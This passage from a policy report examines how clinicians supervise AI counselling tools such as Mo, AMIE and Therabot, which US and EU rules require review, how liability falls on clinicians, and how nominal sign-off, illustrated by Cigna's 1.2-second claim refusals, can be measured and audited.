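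Alan expanded Mo's use in a similar way. Its own employees tried it first, then a small share of members under specially trained GPs, and finally half of the members. Each stage lasted until Mo had met the company's targets for safety and stability. Alan kept full review in place throughout, whereas a counselling service would eventually want to reduce it.

High-risk patients are the other group for whom full review makes sense, even when the tool is no longer new. They might include people who have recently left hospital after a suicide attempt or who have had psychosis. The objection about attention is weakest here because the dangers are less rare, and each missed warning is also more likely to lead to a death. The published pilots have mostly avoided such patients, so nobody knows how many clinicians this would require.

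For these patients, a clinician should probably read each conversation on the same day, looking for gradual changes. This would not replace the safety monitor or the person on call, because even a same-day reading may come hours after a patient said goodbye. If a service can't provide all three, it would be safer not to offer these patients the tool.

### The five designs compared

The designs differ most in what happens when no clinician is available. Alan's doctors staffed the chat from 7 a.m. to midnight and Mo was available from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., so patients could not use Mo when there was no doctor to check it. Patients in Boston could not start a conversation with AMIE without a supervisor. Therabot and Grow Therapy's coach can continue without a clinician, which makes them more useful at night but also more dangerous.

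Constant access to a tool can also make people dependent on it, according to Dominic Candido, a psychologist who is not involved with Therabot. He told Valley News that, for this reason, he is available to his patients for emergencies but not for every question. Some of Therabot's users were disappointed when the trial ended, and Heinz's team now plans a formal handover at the end of each study. Clinicians would have trouble spotting dependence in any single conversation, whenever they read it.

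In the table, "strong", "partial" and "weak" are judgements based on the published accounts, and "unknown" means the accounts don't give enough evidence to judge.

| | g-AMIE | AMIE in the clinic | Mo | Therabot | Grow Therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can clinicians see the work? | Strong: full transcript, but only after the interview | Strong: every message, live | Strong: every message | Strong: staff monitored all replies | Partial: software checks everything, people read a selection |
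| Can they tell good from bad? | Weak: edits seldom improved the diagnosis | Unknown: no conversation needed stopping | Unknown: nobody checked the GPs' ratings | Unknown: 13 corrections, misses not reported | Partial: flags help, misses not reported |
| Can they act in time? | Strong for advice, weak for a crisis during the interview | Strong, except for the first harmful reply | Partial: up to 15 minutes late | Partial: after the user has read the reply | Strong for the automatic pause, unknown for the therapist |
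| Can they change the outcome? | Strong: edit or withhold the message | Strong: stop the chat and correct errors | Strong: hide messages, take over, contact the patient | Partial: contact the user while the chat continues | Strong: switch the coach off or change how it works |
| Can they handle the volume? | Partial: about 60% of a consultation's time | Weak: one doctor per conversation | Unknown: workload not reported | Weak: tested with about 100 users | Strong for software, unknown for human review |
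| Harm it can prevent | Wrong advice, if the doctor notices | Further harmful replies, and decisions based on an error | Decisions based on bad advice, if the GP is quick enough | Later harm from a bad reply or a crisis, if staff reach the user | Further conversation with the coach in a crisis the monitor detects |
| Harm it can only discover afterwards | Distress during the interview | The first harmful reply | Advice the patient has already followed | Inappropriate replies | Missed crises, harmful replies and excessive agreement |
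| If the clinician is absent | The advice waits | No conversation takes place | Mo is closed outside staffed hours, but a late GP leaves bad advice in view | The chat continues, with links to crisis services | The coach continues, or stays paused after a serious alert |

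## Legal duties and nominal sign-off

Whether a company may leave its tool running with no clinician on duty depends partly on where its users live. In the United States, most of the new rules come from the states. They take four forms, and one law often combines several:

- A ban stops companies from offering AI therapy, or professionals from handing therapy over to AI.
- A review duty lets AI do part of the work if a professional checks it.
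- A disclosure duty makes the company tell users that they are talking to software.
- A crisis-protocol duty makes the company plan how its tool will respond to suicidal users.

### Illinois, Nevada and the 2026 bans

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they keep full responsibility for its output (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on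 the harm (Bill Sponsor, 2025).

Nevada's AB 406 began as a ban on AI counselling in public schools and was later broadened considerably. Since July 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that offer what would count as professional mental health care, as well as claims that a system can provide such care, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Professionals may not use AI to treat patients directly. They may use it for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but must check the accuracy of the reports and data it generates. The maximum penalty is $15,000, according to Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025).

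NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada* quotes the state's ban for social workers. The ban covers a system that is "specifically programmed" to provide care. A general chatbot is not specifically programmed for therapy, so someone in Las Vegas can probably still ask ChatGPT for help with panic attacks. The ban restricts purpose-built tools the most, and these are the most likely to have a safety monitor and clinicians supporting them.

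*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to the list, though "ban" is a loose word for some of these laws. Tennessee's law targets companies that present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and a company could stop doing this by rewriting its advertisements. Vermont's law requires a professional's prior approval, a strict review duty that comes close to a ban on live conversation.

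### California's SB 903

California nearly adopted a detailed review duty in SB 903. The bill passed the state senate by 40 votes to 0 and the assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The final text, which CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, would have prohibited anyone from advertising psychotherapy by companion chatbot. In psychotherapy services, and in screening people for them, AI could not do any of the following "without review and approval by a licensed professional":

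- make therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients;
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- decide how urgently someone needed care, or what kind.

The April version of the bill was stricter and would have banned AI from detecting emotions or doing triage at all, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). By the summer, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) had taken a neutral position on the July version, while the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) offered support only if the legislature amended the bill.

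The bill did not define "review and approval". For a treatment plan the meaning is clear enough, since a therapist can read the plan and change it before the patient sees it. For a conversation it could mean approving every reply, reading the transcript that evening, or approving the tool once before anyone uses it, and these give a patient very different protection.

The bill also allowed a wide range of people to approve. Its definition of a licensed professional included social work interns and supervised trainees in psychology, family therapy and counselling. A clinic could therefore have had its AI checked by its least experienced people. They might have done it well, but the bill did not require them to know anything about how language models go wrong.

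According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto message to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on the subject. The bill did let AI give a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional without prior approval, but a professional had to decide what the score meant for the patient's care. Newsom's objection has some merit, because a clinic that screens 200 people a day would get mostly low scores, and people tend to stop reading when they approve such results one after another.

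On the same day, he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities and medical offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (quoted in CalMatters) when software informs a patient's care. AI also may not independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. The April 2026 version, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The signed law is less strict, but the word "ability" is useful because a therapist with four seconds per case arguably lacks the ability to exercise independent judgment.

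### Disclosure and crisis protocols

Utah permits AI counselling tools and regulates how companies present them. Under HB 452, a 2025 law, a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user first gets access, again when the user returns after more than a week away, and whenever the user asks. The law also restricts advertising in the chat and the sale of users' health information. (The prescription pilots run under separate agreements.)

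Companies that do more can get legal protection under HB 452. A company accused of running a chatbot that practised therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe, among other things, how the tool responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm and how licensed therapists take part in development and review, though no therapist has to read any particular conversation.

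California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires companies to warn users that they are talking to an AI if those users could otherwise be misled, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports. Companies must also maintain crisis protocols to prevent harmful content. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, adds independent child safety audits. It also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

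Telling users that they are talking to software is easy and fair, but it does little for safety because most people who confide in ChatGPT already know. A crisis protocol can do more because it applies to every conversation at any hour, but a company can meet a basic requirement for one by showing a hotline number.

### What the review duties leave out

The table checks three American review duties and the European Union's AI Act against the five conditions for effective supervision. The AI Act has the most explicit requirements of the four.

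| | Timing | Workload | Access to transcripts | Competence | Power to stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Approval of AI recommendations, no deadline | Not specified | Not specified | A licence | Can refuse a recommendation |
| Nevada | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A licence | Not specified |
| SB 903 (vetoed) | Approval, no deadline | Not specified | Not specified | A licence, or supervised training for one | Can refuse approval |
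| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | While the system is in use | "Necessary support" for the overseer | Automatic logs | Competence and training | Can override or stop the system |

None of the American rules in the table limits how many cases one professional may approve in a day. A clinic in Illinois could technically comply by having one psychologist approve 2,000 treatment recommendations in a morning. A licensing board might well discipline that psychologist for poor practice, but it would have to rely on general professional standards rather than the AI law.

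Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and halt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article gives a figure for workload. These duties wouldn't cover every AI counselling tool. A therapy app generally counts as high-risk if European law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but a general chatbot usually wouldn't. The duties do not yet bind such medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

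European data protection law already has a test for nominal sign-off. It gives people rights against significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and organisations might try to avoid those rights by having a person approve the decision at the end. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 address this by requiring meaningful oversight, "rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is similarly whether there was "meaningful human involvement". These rules would apply to software that refused someone treatment. A chatbot's clumsy reply to a grieving man is probably not a decision in this sense, even if it hurts him. Britain also regulates mental health software with a medical purpose as a medical device.

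### The FDA and the American Psychological Association

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating a disease. In November 2025 the agency asked its digital health advisers how it should assess generative AI for mental health. The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression and riskier variants, such as one available without a prescription. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The advisers' views do not bind the agency, and the meeting produced no rule on how much human oversight a tool needs.

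SB 903 would have let a tool with FDA clearance for therapeutic conversation talk to patients in California without a professional's review, provided it also complied with federal health privacy law. The exemption would have had little immediate use, because no generative tool had been cleared when the advisers met, but it shows one way to replace review of each conversation with evidence about the product.

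In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinicians' decisions. Under the wellness policy, the agency does not regulate low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle, such as those that help with everyday stress. A company may avoid FDA review by advertising relief from stress instead of treatment for depression, even though some of its users will be depressed. A 2016 statute can also exempt software for clinicians from regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

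The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance leaves psychologists responsible for the final decision when they use AI and warns them against relying on its output uncritically. The association's November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps warns the public not to substitute these tools for a qualified professional. Both are sensible, but they guide individual behaviour and can't give a psychologist more time or transcripts that a company won't release.

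### Liability without control

Suppose a clinic buys an AI counselling tool for a therapist's 50 patients. The therapist approves a weekly summary of each patient's conversations but cannot read the conversations themselves. One summary leaves out that a patient has stopped taking lithium. The therapist approves it, and the patient becomes manic and is badly hurt.

The patient's lawyers can argue that a competent therapist would have asked about medication. The company can argue that its tool only assisted and that the therapist made the final decision. It may call the therapist's failure a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's fault and the injury. American courts do not accept this argument automatically, and usually reject it when the later mistake was foreseeable. But the therapist still has to defend a lawsuit, and perhaps a licence,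 over something the software left out.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's makers, despite having little control over the system.

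California's AB 2575 would have removed the company's defence by barring defendants from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, according to CalMatters. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* reports that the bill would also have protected workers from retaliation for overriding an AI system within their scope of practice. Newsom vetoed this bill as well. Nonalgorithmic reports that he did not want the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints, to rule on clinical standards. It also reports that his veto message did not discuss the defence.

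SB 903 tried to protect clinicians differently. If an employer had "expressly or effectively" required a tool's use, the professional would not have faced discipline under the bill for a violation that resulted solely from a part of the tool outside their control. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. This division was fair, but the word "solely" made the protection narrow. A therapist who approved a faulty summary after a glance would have contributed to the violation, and the employer could have pointed that out even if it had allowed time for only a glance. The protection also did not cover lawsuits by patients.

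Clinicians should still bear some responsibility. A therapist with the full transcript, half an hour and a button that stops the tool has no good excuse for approving a dangerous plan. Papers from the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) include an argument that workers should not be liable for AI errors, whether they followed the tool or overrode it in their professional judgement. This goes too far, because without some liability a reviewer would have less reason to read carefully.

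The supervisor of a trainee therapist also answers for someone else's work, and can face a claim for negligent supervision. But the law gives that supervisor more means of oversight. In California, a trainee in marriage and family therapy must average at least one hour with a supervisor for every five hours of counselling. The supervisor knows the trainee, can listen to sessions and can take the trainee off a case. If the invented AI service met the same standard, and each of its 10,000 daily conversations took the user half an hour, it would have to provide 1,000 hours of supervision a day, which is also the time needed to read every conversation.

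Lay counsellors usually have no professional licence, so formal responsibility tends to rest with the programme and the clinicians who oversee it. Counsellors can still fear being held responsible, as did a Friendship Bench worker who worried about going to jail if a patient died. Their supervisors may also be responsible for care they can't adequately control, particularly if they hear only summaries and have no psychiatrist to call. A clinician who supervises an AI tool can face the same problem with thousands of patients at once, and with a company between the clinician and those patients.

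### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurance provides a well-documented example of doctors signing decisions without reading the claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American insurer. The software compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, it sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the refusal.

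Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds. Insurance regulators expected doctors in this role to examine patients' records and use their medical judgement, which nobody can do in a second.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple way to match codes and speed up payment for routine tests, with no AI involved. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment.

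Those points are relevant but don't answer the main criticism. A patient who has already had a test can still be left with the bill. And if matching codes needed no medical judgement, the doctors' signatures only gave the impression that someone had used it. The example is more useful because it involved no AI. It suggests that nominal sign-off comes from how an organisation arranges the work, and that a better model would not have made those doctors read the files.

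A low number of complaints would not have shown that the system was working, either. According to documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal for one test it considered adding to PxDx. A distressed chatbot user seems even less likely to file a formal complaint.

### Measuring nominal sign-off

Regulators, clinics and companies can look for nominal sign-off in five figures. Each has an innocent explanation, so they need to be read together.

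| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Far too short to read the material | Very short cases |
| Share of outputs changed | Close to zero | The tool is good |
| Planted faults caught | Few, or far fewer when the software has marked the case safe | The planted faults were unusually subtle |
| Alerts answered on time | Many late, especially at night | A sudden surge in use |
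| Times a supervisor restricted or stopped the tool | None, despite known harmful replies | Few users, or low-risk ones |

Time per case is the easiest to check. Brysbaert estimated in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) that adults read English silently at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a conversation of 1,200 words takes about five minutes to read. If the median review lasts 20 seconds, the typical reviewer has time to read only about 80 of those words. A long review is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

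The average response time for alerts can mislead in either direction. If clinicians answer 95 alerts in two minutes each and five in six hours each, the average is about 20 minutes, which is much longer than most users waited and much shorter than the rest did. A service should report the share of alerts it answered within the deadline and list the longest delays, with separate figures for nights and weekends.

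One way to test whether supervisors have real power is to count how often they restrict the tool. The hypothetical service gives about one seriously harmful reply a day. If its clinicians went a year, and about 365 such replies, without restricting the tool, they either were not finding the faults or could not act on them. In contrast, the supervisors in Boston who stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations may have had no reason to.

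The share of outputs that reviewers change is the most tempting figure and the hardest to interpret. Imagine two reviewers who each check 1,000 AI-written plans and change only the faulty ones they notice:

| | Careful reviewer, good tool | Careless reviewer, poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 20 | 180 |
| Share of faults the reviewer notices | 90% | 10% |
| Plans changed | 18 (1.8%) | 18 (1.8%) |
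| Faulty plans that reach patients | 2 | 162 |
| Planted faults caught, out of 50 | About 45 | About 5 |

Both reviewers change 1.8% of plans, but the second reviewer's patients receive 81 times as many faulty plans, a difference that shows up only in the results for the planted faults.

A high rate of changes isn't necessarily good either. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. If a regulator set a minimum rate of changes, reviewers could meet it with trivial edits. It would be more useful for a second clinician to judge whether each output in a sample was safe to send, with changed and unchanged outputs mixed together and unlabelled.

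Companies also have a reason to choose flattering figures, so someone outside the company needs access to the records. WilmerHale notes that California, Connecticut and Virginia now have laws that recognise independent bodies to audit AI. An auditor could recalculate review times from the logs and insert its own test cases, which would be harder for a company to prepare for.

### Bans, mandatory review and rules on outcomes

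Supporters of bans argue that therapy is too risky to hand to software that nobody can fully predict, and that patients in distress can't easily judge its quality. Companies also can't weaken a ban by appointing a nominal supervisor. In a statement from his office, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 903, similarly said that AI can be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

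Critics reply that a ban can also harm patients. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The foundation generally favours light regulation, but its concern is serious in places with few therapists, if such a treatment exists. Therabot's trial suggests that one might, at least when staff monitor its use, but bans can make this harder to test. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited research exemption from the state's act, on the grounds that studies with safeguards could advance knowledge while protecting consumers. SB 903 would have exempted research by academic and nonprofit institutions from the start.

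Mandatory review keeps a professional involved and gives patients someone to hold responsible. It suits outputs that can wait, such as a treatment plan or a change in medication. In conversation, review either delays the reply or happens after the patient has read it. A law that requires approval without providing time for it also risks the kind of nominal sign-off seen at Cigna. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring that reviewers have access to transcripts, a deadline for each kind of output, a limit on daily caseload and the power to suspend the tool. The caseload limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would at least prevent a reviewer from approving 2,000 outputs in a morning.

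Rules on outcomes would let companies choose their own oversight as long as patients were safe, without requiring human review that adds nothing. Utah's HB 452 is a step toward such rules. A company's safety policy must describe testing to make sure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

The worst outcomes are rare and hard to count. Suppose, to use invented rates, that one in 10,000 patients of human therapists dies by suicide in a year and that a dangerous tool doubles that rate. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the tool would cause more than 20 extra deaths during the trial. Companies would also have to follow users after they stopped using the app, and those that run general chatbots often don't know who their users are.

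An outcome rule would therefore have to rely partly on earlier warning signs that regulators can check within weeks, such as late responses to alerts, harmful replies in a random sample and planted test emergencies that were missed. These signs measure supervision as much as outcomes, so regulators would ask for many of the same records under either kind of rule.
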